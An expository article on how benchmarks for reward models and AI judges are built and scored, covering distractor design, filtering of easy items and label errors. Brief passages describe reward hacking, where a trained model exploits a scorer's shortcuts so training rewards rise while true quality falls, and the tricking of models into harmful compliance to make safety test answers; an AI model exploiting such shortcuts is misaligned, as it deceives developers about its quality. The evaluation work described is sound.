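# Building benchmarks for reward models and AI judges: matched wrong answers and leakage control

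## What a test item for a reward model or judge contains

Reward models and AI judges evaluate the answers of other AI systems. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for better answers. A judge is a language model prompted to say which of several answers is best, or whether one answer is correct. Developers of language models rely on both, so they need to know how often the scores and verdicts are right. They measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a correct answer and one or more wrong ones. The system under test receives the answers without their labels, and its result is the share of questions on which it ranks the correct answer first.

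How informative a reward model's or judge's score is depends largely on the wrong answers in the test. If they are all shorter than the correct ones, for instance, a system can get a perfect score by always picking the longest answer.

### Training, selection and grading

Reward models are mainly tools for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes runs of thousands or millions of batches, which produce far more scores than people could check by hand. Developers can often do without a reward model when a program can verify the result, as with a sum or a piece of code. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges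 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this does not extend to tasks whose output nobody can check directly. For those tasks, a reward model or a judge still supplies the training signal.

A reward model can also improve answers without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Developers use the same procedure to build training data, keeping only the top-ranked answers.

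Judges do much of the grading, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three formats: the judge rates a single answer, say from 1 to 10; it compares two answers and picks the better one; or it grades an answer against a reference answer, which helps when the judge may lack the facts. The same judge can be used for both grading and training. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o graded answers to SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and also set the reward during training on factual questions, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

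A scorer with a systematic fault passes it on to whatever it trains. The same paper warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers as correct, which rewards the model in training for writing at length. Reward models have a similar weakness because they learn from a finite number of human comparisons, and the humans disagree with one another. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes how the resulting models pick up shortcuts that reinforcement learning then exploits. The damage does not show up in the scores used for training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained language models against ordinary judges and found that the judge in the training loop gave higher and higher rewards, while a separate judge used as the standard began to give lower ones.

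This is the main reason to test the scorer separately. One could instead train a language model with each candidate reward model and see how it turns out, but that is expensive, and a poor outcome may have other causes. For years, developers held back some human comparisons and counted how often the reward model agreed with them. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) observed in *RewardBench* that accuracy on the older sets of this kind tops out between 60 and 70%, because the people who labelled them disagreed so often. It is therefore hard to tell whether a reward model that scores 68% is nearly perfect or mediocre. Questions with a verifiable answer avoid that ceiling, at least in principle.

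### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley–Terry formula

The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Its training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which an annotator preferred. To connect numbers with preferences, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, a) is the score for answer a to prompt x, the probability that a is preferable to b is

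P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x, a)) gives an equivalent form:

P(a beats b) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))]

The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimises the average of −log P(preferred answer beats the other). A pair that the model ranks correctly with a lead of 1 adds about 0.31 to the sum being averaged, while a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 1.31, so most of the correction comes from wrongly ranked pairs.

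The formula also limits what a benchmark can ask. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, which means that training never fixes a zero point, and a score of 3.2 does not by itself mean "correct". Nor can one compare the raw scores of different reward models, since their scales vary widely, as Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, note. What one can compare is how they order answers to the same prompt. (Yan and colleagues built their own benchmark for the grading role, where the system sees a reference answer and one candidate and has to say whether the candidate is correct. No ranking is involved there.)

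### The item and how to score it

An item is one test case: a prompt, a correct answer and at least one wrong answer. The gold answer is the one that the benchmark labels correct, and a distractor is one that it labels wrong. Many papers call them "chosen" and "rejected", words left over from the human comparisons. A simple item might have this prompt:

"A train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. What is its average speed in metres per second?"

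The gold answer is 20 m/s, because 180 km divided by 2.5 hours is 72 km/h, and dividing by 3.6 converts that to metres per second. One distractor is 25 m/s, the result of dividing by 2 hours instead of 2.5. It is a good distractor because somebody could plausibly make this mistake, and a system has to check the division to notice it.

RewardBench made the pair the standard format. Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, assembled 2,985 items in four categories (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning), each with a prompt, one gold answer and one distractor. They added test sets from earlier preference data as a fifth category with half the weight. The pairs came about in quite different ways. For some chat items the gold answer came from a strong model and the distractor from a weak one; the code items set a correct program against one with a bug. The reward model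 scores the two answers separately, without seeing them side by side, and wins the item if the gold answer's score is higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins:

accuracy = (number of items with r(x, gold) > r(x, distractor)) / (number of items)

A system that picks at random from each pair gets 50% on average. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) reported that many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing on its difficult pairs. The larger part of that benchmark has 350 pairs, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), and random guessing on 350 pairs scores between about 45 and 55% in most runs. A score on a small benchmark therefore has to be some way above 50% to show that a system does better than guessing.

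Some judges that compare two answers tend to favour whichever comes first. The usual remedy is to present each pair in both orders, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) does. Reward models do not need this precaution.

Adding distractors makes a correct guess less likely. In five of its six domains, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives each item one gold answer and three distractors, and the reward model gets the item right only if it scores the gold answer above all three. The train item could take this form with two more distractors: 72 m/s, from forgetting to convert the units, and 1,200 m/s, from computing metres per minute and writing the wrong unit. If scores are random, each of n answers is equally likely to score highest, so the chance level is 1/n, or 25% for four answers. Malik and colleagues wanted a lower chance level because it leaves more room for improvement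 and keeps weak systems from clustering near chance on hard subsets.

The chance level depends on the procedure as well as on n. A judge that works through a four-answer item in pairs has to prefer the gold answer in all three of its comparisons. If it guessed independently at random each time, it would succeed on 12.5% of items. A reward model's chance level stays at 25% because it gives the gold answer a single score, which is used in all three comparisons.

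Scores from the two formats are therefore not interchangeable. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling dialogues, tests the same reward models both ways. The leading model ranked 84% of pairs correctly but picked the best answer from a larger group only 61% of the time. A weaker model fell from 70% to 40%. A model gets a group item wrong if it scores even one distractor above the best answer, and best-of-n sampling fails in the same way.

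### Four ways an item can fail

A win is supposed to show that the system prefers the gold answer because it is correct, but the benchmark records only the preference. Judges also weigh other qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare answers on 87 separate qualities, then estimated how much each quality counted towards each judge's overall choice. For one judge, Gemma-3-27B, empathy counted for more than correctness. That may be reasonable in a conversation about grief, but on the train item it would be a fault that the item should expose. An item can fail to expose such a fault in four common ways.

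The item may be trivial, meaning that nearly every system tested gets it right. If the distractor for the train question were "Trains are a popular way to travel", probably no current reward model or judge would choose it, so the item wouldn't help us find out which of them can divide by 2.5. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and set aside 8% of the items because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. Trivial items also shrink the differences between systems' overall scores. If 60% of a benchmark is trivial, two systems that are 10 points apart on the rest will be 4 points apart overall. Items can also become trivial as systems improve.

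An item may give its answer away through a correctness cue, which is a feature such as length, formatting or wording that goes with the gold label without making the answer correct. Suppose the gold answer sets out the division and the conversion in full sentences and the distractor reads only "25 m/s". A system that favours long answers will pick the gold answer, and would still pick it if it ended in 25. Authorship can also be a cue. The 447 mathematics items in RewardBench pair solutions written by humans with wrong solutions written by language models, so a reward model could in principle do well by telling human mathematics from machine mathematics. *RM-Bench* (2024) uses the same model to write both answers and adds versions in several styles.

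The distractor may also be right, most obviously when a question has several good answers. Malik and colleagues give the example of naming a colour of the rainbow. They put such questions in a separate domain with its own scoring rule, so that a reward model does not lose points for ranking "green" above "red". It can also happen with the train question, if a model that was supposed to write a wrong answer writes "72 km/h, which is 20 metres per second". A distractor that contains the correct answer, or an equivalent of it, is said to have answer leakage. A less clear-cut case would be a distractor that works out 20 m/s and then gives 25 m/s in its last line. When both answers are fully correct, even a perfect system has no basis for choosing between them and should lose about half of such items.

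Finally, the gold label may be wrong. If the benchmark's author made the slip with the 2 hours and labelled 25 m/s as gold, every system that can do the arithmetic would be marked wrong on the item, and some that can't would be marked right. Land and Bikel found published items with this problem, including one on Japanese business etiquette whose gold answer states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. If 5% of the pairs in a benchmark are labelled the wrong way round, a system that always prefers the correct answer scores 95%. These errors matter little when a system is close to guessing, but if it scores 94%, most of its apparent mistakes could come from the labels.

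## Removing questions that are too easy

Questions that nearly every system gets right do little to show which system is better, so benchmark builders try to remove them. They usually test some models on the questions and keep the ones those models struggle with. But this makes the benchmark depend on those particular models' failures, some of which are really errors in the labels.

### Trivial or merely easy

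An easy item can still be useful. Item response theory, the branch of test statistics behind Land and Bikel's audit, separates two properties of an item. Its difficulty is the level of ability at which a system's chance of success lies halfway between guessing and certainty. Its discrimination is how steeply that chance rises around that level. For a pair, where guessing gives 50%, a simplified version of the formula is

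P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5 / [1 + exp(−a(θ − b))]

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty and a the discrimination. The scale puts the average system at 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an item has a = 2 and b = −1. A weak system at −2 gets it right 56% of the time, an average system 94% and a strong one at +2 99.9%. The item is easy, but it separates weak systems from average ones. If b is −5 instead, even the weak system succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the item is trivial.

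The share of systems that pass an item is therefore not enough to decide whether to remove it. An item that 110 of 114 models get right is worth keeping if the other four are the weakest of the group, but if the four failures are scattered at random, they are mostly noise. The decision also depends on which models are being tested, since an item that is trivial for the largest judges may still separate better small reward models from worse ones.

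Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, show which items best distinguish one judge from another. They pooled 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval (a set of answers labelled as supported by evidence or hallucinated), and counted how many of 13 judges got each one wrong. They then used the same items to compare OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap service that returns a verdict without any text. Both scored above 99% on the 3,286 items (68%) that all 13 judges got right, and both scored 9.6% on the 311 items that at least ten got wrong. Nearly all of the difference came from the 614 items that three to nine judges got wrong, where GPT-6 led by 13 to 15 points. Its lead was 1.7 points over the whole pool, but would be more than 5 without the items that all 13 judges got right.

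### Letting models attempt the questions first

The simplest filter is to run a panel of models on the finished benchmark and drop every item that they all answer the same way. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of 20,986 items this way. Removing an item that every model gets right cannot change the ranking within the panel, because the item adds one to every model's total.

Tan and colleagues filter earlier, before forming any pairs. To build JudgeBench, they took questions with known answers, sampled k answers to each from GPT-4o, and dropped the question if all k were right or all k were wrong. Each remaining question has at least one correct and one incorrect answer, which they pair to make an item. They reason that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

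If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the samples are independent, the question survives with probability

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

With eight samples, a question that the model gets right half the time has a 99% chance of being kept. That chance falls to 34% if the model is right 95% of the time, and to under 1% if it is right 99.9% of the time. The filter is therefore gradual, and some fairly easy questions get through. The train question would almost certainly be removed, because a current model would answer 20 m/s in all eight samples, leaving no wrong answer to pair with it.

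Tan and colleagues tested their premise by having models solve the benchmark's questions as well as judge the pairs. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, which is consistent with the premise. The two rates differ much more within subjects. GPT-4o solved 74% of the code questions and judged 60% of the code pairs correctly, while in mathematics it solved 59% and judged 75% correctly. A hard mathematics question can apparently have a wrong answer that is easy to spot, so selecting questions that are hard to answer leaves in some pairs that are easy to judge.

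Easy questions can also be removed by keeping only those that some judge gets wrong. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, a benchmark of 2,092 pairs in which a language model had planted an error in the wrong answer. Most of the seven judges tested scored above 90% on most measures, which left little difference to compare. The researchers therefore formed a harder subset, Hard-Empirical, from the 245 pairs that at least one of the seven judged wrongly.

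### Adversarial filtering

Dropping a question is wasteful if the only thing wrong with it is a weak distractor. Adversarial filtering keeps the question and replaces the distractor. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method for a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The correct ending comes from the video's real caption, and the wrong ones come from a language model. The procedure is as follows:

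1. The language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and nine of them form the current set of distractors.
2. A random 80% of the questions serve to train a classifier that tells real endings from machine-written ones. The other 20% are for testing.
3. In each test question, the program finds distractors that the classifier scores below the real ending. It replaces two of these easy ones with endings from the pool that score higher.
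4. The program makes a new random split, trains a new classifier, and repeats until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Because the split changes each time, every question eventually has its distractors tested by a classifier that did not train on it. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues chose classifiers that pick up on style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text is. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then had to check the results, because a search for convincing wrong endings also turns up reasonable ones. People could answer 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time could answer fewer than 60%.

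BERT, a language model that Google released the same year, soon scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still got 74.8% when they hid the start of the story, so much of its success came from the endings alone. They ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's original language model, however many rounds they ran, but it fell below 30% on endings from OpenAI's first GPT model. A filter can only choose among the candidates it receives, and the older model had not written enough convincing ones. The new benchmark, HellaSwag, used GPT to generate its endings. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT scored 47.3%.

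Later benchmark builders have set the difficulty by choosing distractors from different parts of a ranked list of candidates. *PerCoR* (2025), a Persian sentence-completion benchmark, also describes two new versions of HellaSwag. The program drew distractors for the harder version at random from the ten most confusing candidates, while for the easier version it skipped the top three and drew from the next twenty. Human accuracy changed only modestly between versions.

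A variant called AFLite, described in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), goes back to removing whole items. A language model, the adversary, first turns each item into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the items and has each one predict the labels of items outside its subset. An item's predictability is the share of those predictions that are correct. AFLite removes items whose predictability is above a threshold, then repeats the cycle until few items exceed it. In most of the paper's tests, the first round removed more than half of the items.

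### A lower and an upper limit for each distractor

All of these filters favour harder items, and none of them separates answers with subtle errors from answers with no errors. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) added an upper limit on difficulty in *Proof2Hybrid*. They had five language models introduce errors into definitions and proofs from an online reference work on algebraic geometry. Four other models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B) then each judged every altered text three times, giving 12 verdicts per text. They kept a distractor if it was judged wrong 7 to 10 times.

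The upper limit removes errors that are too obvious. A distractor with 11 or 12 verdicts against it fooled the panel at most once. Our 25 m/s example would probably get 12 out of 12. The lower limit is meant to remove altered texts that are ambiguous, depend on theorems they don't quote, or happen to be correct. Peng and colleagues observed that models which find no flaw tend to call a text correct, so an alteration that introduced no error should get few verdicts against it.

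If the verdicts were independent, a distractor that models catch 70% of the time would have about an 80% chance of staying in. The chance would be 12% for one they catch 95% of the time and only 4% for one they catch 30% of the time. The rule therefore removes nearly all real errors that are too subtle for most of the panel, along with the mistaken alterations, leaving the benchmark with few errors that four models from 2025 could not catch.

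The rule seems to keep the labels accurate. Peng and colleagues asked mathematicians to check the finished benchmark, and more than 98.75% of the distractors were both wrong and plausible. Each question has four distractors, so about 95% of questions should be entirely sound (0.9875 to the fourth power), which is roughly what the mathematicians found.

### Judges that select their own test

Choosing items based on a judge's failures biases the benchmark against that judge. Suppose three judges, A, B and C, are each right on 90% of 1,000 items, with independent errors. The builder keeps only the 190 items that A or B got wrong. These include all 100 of A's mistakes and all 100 of B's, so A and B each score 47%, while C, which wasn't used in the selection, still scores 90%. Real judges' errors overlap, which narrows the gap, but it closes only if C fails on the same items as the others.

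Phang and colleagues measured the effect by filtering four datasets with 18 different adversaries. Stronger adversaries made the tests harder for all models. On one dataset, where most models had scored between 80 and 90%, no model got above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the models' ranking depended on the adversary. When the filter used a model's own base model, nearly every model fell several places and none rose.

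JudgeBench has the same problem. Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs and 56.6% on its own. On each set, the more accurate judge was the model that had not written the answers.

Some results point the other way. BERT was the filter for HellaSwag and still outscored every other model tested on it. Two of the four models that filtered Proof2Hybrid's distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, came first and third on the benchmark. A strong model can therefore keep its lead despite the handicap, but we can't tell how large the handicap was because nobody ran the same test with distractors filtered by other models.

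Li, Liu and colleagues responded to the objection by building a second hard subset for JUDGEREVA-STANDARD without looking at any judge's errors. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 288 of the original pairs and asked it to make both answers less clear-cut. Gemini added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong answer, but left the wrong answer's planted error in place. This worked for 139 pairs, which they called Hard-Constructed.

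The two subsets produce very different scores. On the 245 pairs selected by judge errors, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 89.7%, and the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, scored about 27%, far below chance. On the 139 constructed pairs, they scored 76% and 51%. Selecting by judge errors also changed the mix of error types. Fabricated facts make up a quarter of the full benchmark but 62% of Hard-Empirical. GPT-4o-mini caught only one in eight of those, so the subset consists largely of errors that the weakest judge misses.

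The selection removed only pairs that all seven judges got right, so this matters less for ranking those judges than for evaluating new ones or for claims about particular kinds of error. For example, Sonnet trailed the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 11 points on Hard-Empirical at noticing that an answer had left out an essential condition, but the gap disappeared on Hard-Constructed. On both, judges with high overall scores were not always the best at noticing omissions.

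I would not treat Hard-Constructed as the neutral standard, though.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the changes, is also one of the seven judges (it came third). The margins of error are wide because there are only 139 pairs. On the 30 pairs with omissions, five of the seven judges preferred the correct answer less than 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be because the flaw added to the correct answer sometimes outweighed the omission in the other one, in which case the label would be doubtful.

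### Wrong labels collect among the hard items

Keeping only the items a judge fails also concentrates label errors. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, 20 of them labelled the wrong way round, and a judge picks the truly better answer 95% of the time. It makes 49 mistakes on the 980 correctly labelled pairs. On the 20 mislabelled pairs it picks the better answer 19 times, and these count as failures too. A builder who keeps only the failed items gets 49 correctly labelled pairs and 19 mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 28%.

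The problem gets worse as judges improve. With a judge that is right 99% of the time, about 10 sound pairs and 20 mislabelled ones remain, so two thirds of the hard set is mislabelled. The share also depends on the selection rule. With seven independent judges at 95%, keeping every pair that at least one of them fails leaves about 296 sound pairs and all 20 mislabelled ones, so 6% of the set is mislabelled. Keeping only pairs that all seven fail would leave almost only mislabelled ones. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so a few sound pairs would survive even that rule.

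Human checks support this. In a subset of 990 items, Li, Miao and colleagues found 55 where both JEV and GPT-6 disagreed with the label. Team members re-judged these items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. They agreed with the label on only 9, agreed with the two judges on 30, and could not decide on 16. On 20 control items where both judges had matched the label, the team agreed with the label 18 times. HaluEval accounts for 24 of the 30 items where the team agreed with the judges, so the rate is not typical of every benchmark. But even on the 29 items from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the team confirmed only 8 labels.

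Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two datasets where five people had labelled each item. The stronger the adversary, the less the five agreed on the items that remained after filtering. Some of those items may be truly difficult and others ambiguous or mislabelled, but the filter doesn't distinguish between them. It makes sense to have people check the labels after filtering, since in the example above they would have to read only 68 pairs instead of 1,000.

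### Which benchmarks are near their ceiling

In 2026, Li, Miao and colleagues ran their judges on three of the main benchmarks: a sample of 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, all 350 JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o, and a sample of 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, with four answers each. The table gives the accuracy of a few of these judges, in per cent.

| System | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
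|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 87.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 | 75 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 94.0 | 71.1 | 79 |
| JEV | 92.5 | 78.6 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1 | 64.0 | – |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

RewardBench no longer separates reward models and AI judges well. All 15 language-model judges in the study scored between 87.5% and 94.3%, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as the best of them.

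Only the strongest judges are close to the ceiling on JudgeBench. GPT-4o scored 56.6% when the benchmark appeared, and the best model that Tan and colleagues reported, o3-mini, scored 80.9%. They used a stricter rule, which counts a verdict as wrong if it changes with the order of the answers. GPT-6 Astra now misses 24 of the 350 pairs, and the human check confirmed the benchmark's label on just 5 of those, so a better judge has very little left to gain. The benchmark is still useful for cheaper judges and reward models, which score between the mid-fifties and the high seventies.

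RewardBench 2 appears to leave the most room for improvement. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it contains 1,865 items, 1,763 of them in the four-answer format. A sample of 100 is too small to rank the three systems tested on it, because each score has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points either way. But all three scored well below their results on RewardBench.

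## Where the wrong answers come from

Benchmark builders get candidate distractors in several ways. Some collect natural errors, which are mistakes a model made while trying to answer correctly. Others use planted errors, which a person or a prompted model puts into an answer on purpose. The method affects which errors the benchmark contains, how hard they are to notice, and whether anything besides the error distinguishes the distractor from the gold answer.

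### Answers from weaker models

The simplest method is to give a strong model and a weak one the same prompt and use the weak model's answer as the distractor. RewardBench got some of its chat items this way. The errors are natural, but many are so bad that any system can spot them.

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a more careful version. They had 14 models, from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, answer about 3,200 real user prompts. GPT-4 rated each answer on a five-point scale, and they paired answers whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points. This excludes the most lopsided pairs, but the labels depend on GPT-4's ratings. In a check with human annotators, GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmful-request pairs.

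Tan and colleagues decided against mixing answers from different models in JudgeBench. They expected the weaker models' mistakes to be too easy to find, and worried that judges would go by each model's style or favour their own answers. Malik and colleagues later tested part of this concern on the factual questions in RewardBench 2. They built some items from four answers by one model and others from answers by randomly chosen models, and found no clear difference in difficulty. Reward models' scores on the two versions correlated above 0.85. In the mixed version, any model could supply the gold answer or a distractor, so knowing which model wrote an answer revealed little about whether it was correct. The risk seems to arise mainly when one model writes most of the gold answers and another writes most of the distractors.

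Some wrong answers are hard to get from strong models. The safety items in RewardBench 2 need answers that wrongly comply with a request, and most recent models correctly refuse. Malik and colleagues therefore added older and deliberately permissive models to the pool. For some items, they also had to trick models into complying by using system prompts, which are instructions that a model reads before the user's prompt.

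### Sampling one model and grading the results

JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers that GPT-4o gave to the same question. This requires a way to grade the answers, so Tan and colleagues chose questions that come with an answer and a checking program: college-level multiple choice from MMLU-Pro, reasoning puzzles and competition mathematics from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

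The checkers were too strict about format. On the train question, for instance, a program that looks for "20 m/s" might reject "20 metres per second", and the benchmark would then include a correct answer as a distractor. Tan and colleagues added a second check, in which GPT-4o-mini extracted the final answer and decided whether it was correct regardless of format. They dropped every answer on which the two checks disagreed. The finished benchmark has 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

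GPT-4o scored 50.9% on these pairs when prompted only for a verdict, and 56.6% when it had to write its own answer first. A judge has to pick the gold answer in both orders to pass a pair, so guessing independently each time would pass only 25% of them. Reward models score each answer separately, so their chance level is 50%. Tan and colleagues report that a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 62.3%, while the language model it was built on scored 40.9% as a judge. They credit the specialised training, but some of that gap comes from the difference in scoring rules.

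Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took many more samples. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), draws on five tests with automatic checkers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four models each answered up to 500 prompts per test, 32 times per prompt. The researchers dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were correct, with exceptions for tests that had few usable prompts. They kept 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers.

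PPE's upper limit removes more easy questions than JudgeBench's rule does. A question that a model gets right 95% of the time has a 34% chance of passing JudgeBench's rule with eight samples, but only a 7% chance of passing PPE's, which requires at least four wrong answers out of 32.

The lower limit is meant to remove questions that a model gets right only by lucky guessing. A model may reason nonsensically and still pick the right option, and the checker would then label the nonsense as correct. The limit removes only some of these questions, because a model that guesses among ten options will still be right at least four times out of 32 on about 40% of questions, and those stay in.

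With 32 graded answers per prompt, Frick and colleagues can simulate best-of-n sampling for any n up to 32. They also drew five pairs of answers per prompt to test AI judges. The best system, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, averaged 69% on the pairs.

Natural errors can also contain cues to which answer is correct. Frick and colleagues included a crude baseline that favours verbose answers, and it averaged 46%, close to guessing. But it scored only 31% on the coding pairs, so a rule that picked the less verbose program would have scored about 69%, more than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in the comparison.

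### Planting an error in a correct answer

Builders have little control over the kinds of mistakes they get by sampling wrong answers, and much more when they plant the errors. For JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, Li, Liu and colleagues took questions with known answers from medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded each short correct answer into three to five sentences, then wrote a flawed version with one of four types of error. The table applies each type to an invented sentence, "Heavy rain often floods the lower road unless the pumps are running."

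| Error type | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Adds a plausible claim with no support | "Heavy rain often floods the lower road unless the pumps are running, as a 1987 survey found." |
| Logical reversal | Flips one logical relationship | "Heavy rain often floods the lower road if the pumps are running." |
| Overclaim | Turns a qualified statement into an absolute one | "Heavy rain always floods the lower road unless the pumps are running." |
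| Omission | Deletes an essential condition | "Heavy rain often floods the lower road." |

A separate call to GPT-4o rated how subtle each error was, from 1 to 5, where 5 means that only an expert would notice. If the rating was below 4, GPT-4o tried again, up to three times. The rating never reached 4 on 431 of the 2,092 items, and the average rating was 3.82. Li, Liu and colleagues kept the 431 items after a member of the team checked by hand that each error was present and of the right type. Leaving these items out changes no judge's score on any measure by more than 2.4 points. The other 1,661 items went through automatic checks only.

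The ratings only weakly predict how hard an item is. Judges did somewhat worse on items with higher ratings, but the rank correlation was only −0.115.

Each error type has 523 items, so the benchmark can show which errors a judge misses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the correct answer on 97 to 99% of the items with fabrications, reversals and overclaims, but on only 86% of those with omissions. GPT-4o-mini showed nearly the opposite pattern, scoring 95% on omissions and 67% on fabrications. An overall score would hide these differences, and JudgeBench could not show them because its pairs aren't labeled by error type.

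Planting errors is also common in tests of process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. *PRMBench* (2025) has 6,216 items with 83,456 labelled steps, and its error types include redundant steps and steps that contradict earlier ones. Language models wrote the altered steps and human annotators verified them, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) more specifically reports manual verification of a subset. For *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), GPT-4o planted errors of a given type in verified reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether each result looked plausible and contained an error of the intended type. It accepted 92.7%, leaving 2,995 items.

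The planted error may not be the only one in the text. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested reviewing models on documents with five planted errors each and counted every other finding as a false alarm, even if it was a real mistake already in the document. Pairs have the same weakness if the supposedly correct answer is flawed. Real texts also tend to contain more errors than test texts, and a test with one error per text cannot show how well a judge handles several. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a checking system found about two missing facts per real note but only 1.1 per test note, where the researchers had planted one error each.

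### Asking for a wrong answer

A builder can also ask a model for a wrong answer directly, without starting from a correct one. Malik and colleagues did this for part of the factuality set in RewardBench 2, using a system prompt that asked for subtle factual errors without specifying which ones.

The most common problem with asking a model to write wrong answers is that it doesn't do as told. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. For one subset, they asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or incorrect. Most of its answers were either correct or obviously wrong, and only 47 pairs remained after filtering and manual inspection. Current models are probably better at this, but the benchmark builder still has to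 check that each answer is wrong.

For RewardBench 2, GPT-4o first labelled every answer as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then formed items of four answers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate answer in each. They discarded an item if Claude picked a different answer from the one GPT-4o had labelled accurate, which removed around 30% of the items. Some of those probably had wrong labels, but others may have been sound and just too difficult for one of the two models.

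### Answering a slightly different question

If we change "2.5 hours" to "2 hours" in the train question, a competent model will answer 25 m/s and show correct working. That answer becomes a distractor when we pair it with the original question. This method produces fluent text with no deliberate mistakes, so a system can reject it only by detecting that it doesn't fit the prompt.

Most of LLMBar's harder items work like this. For 134 pairs, Zeng and colleagues searched a dataset for an instruction that was similar to the original but not too similar, and used its existing answer as the distractor. They reversed the usual roles: a weak 7-billion-parameter model wrote the gold answer, and the distractor came from a stronger model or a person. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 rewrote the instruction and ChatGPT answered the new version. ChatGPT could not do the rewriting, and GPT-4 tended to make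 the same kind of change each time, replacing a phrase with a related one.

The researchers then ran four judges based on ChatGPT on every candidate pair, in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked and corrected the remaining pairs by hand. Expert annotators agreed with one another on 94% of a sample. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 93.5% on LLMBar's 100 ordinary pairs but 64.2% on those with a neighbouring instruction. Its score on the neighbouring-instruction pairs rose to 78.7% when the prompt included general rules, such as giving priority to whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction.

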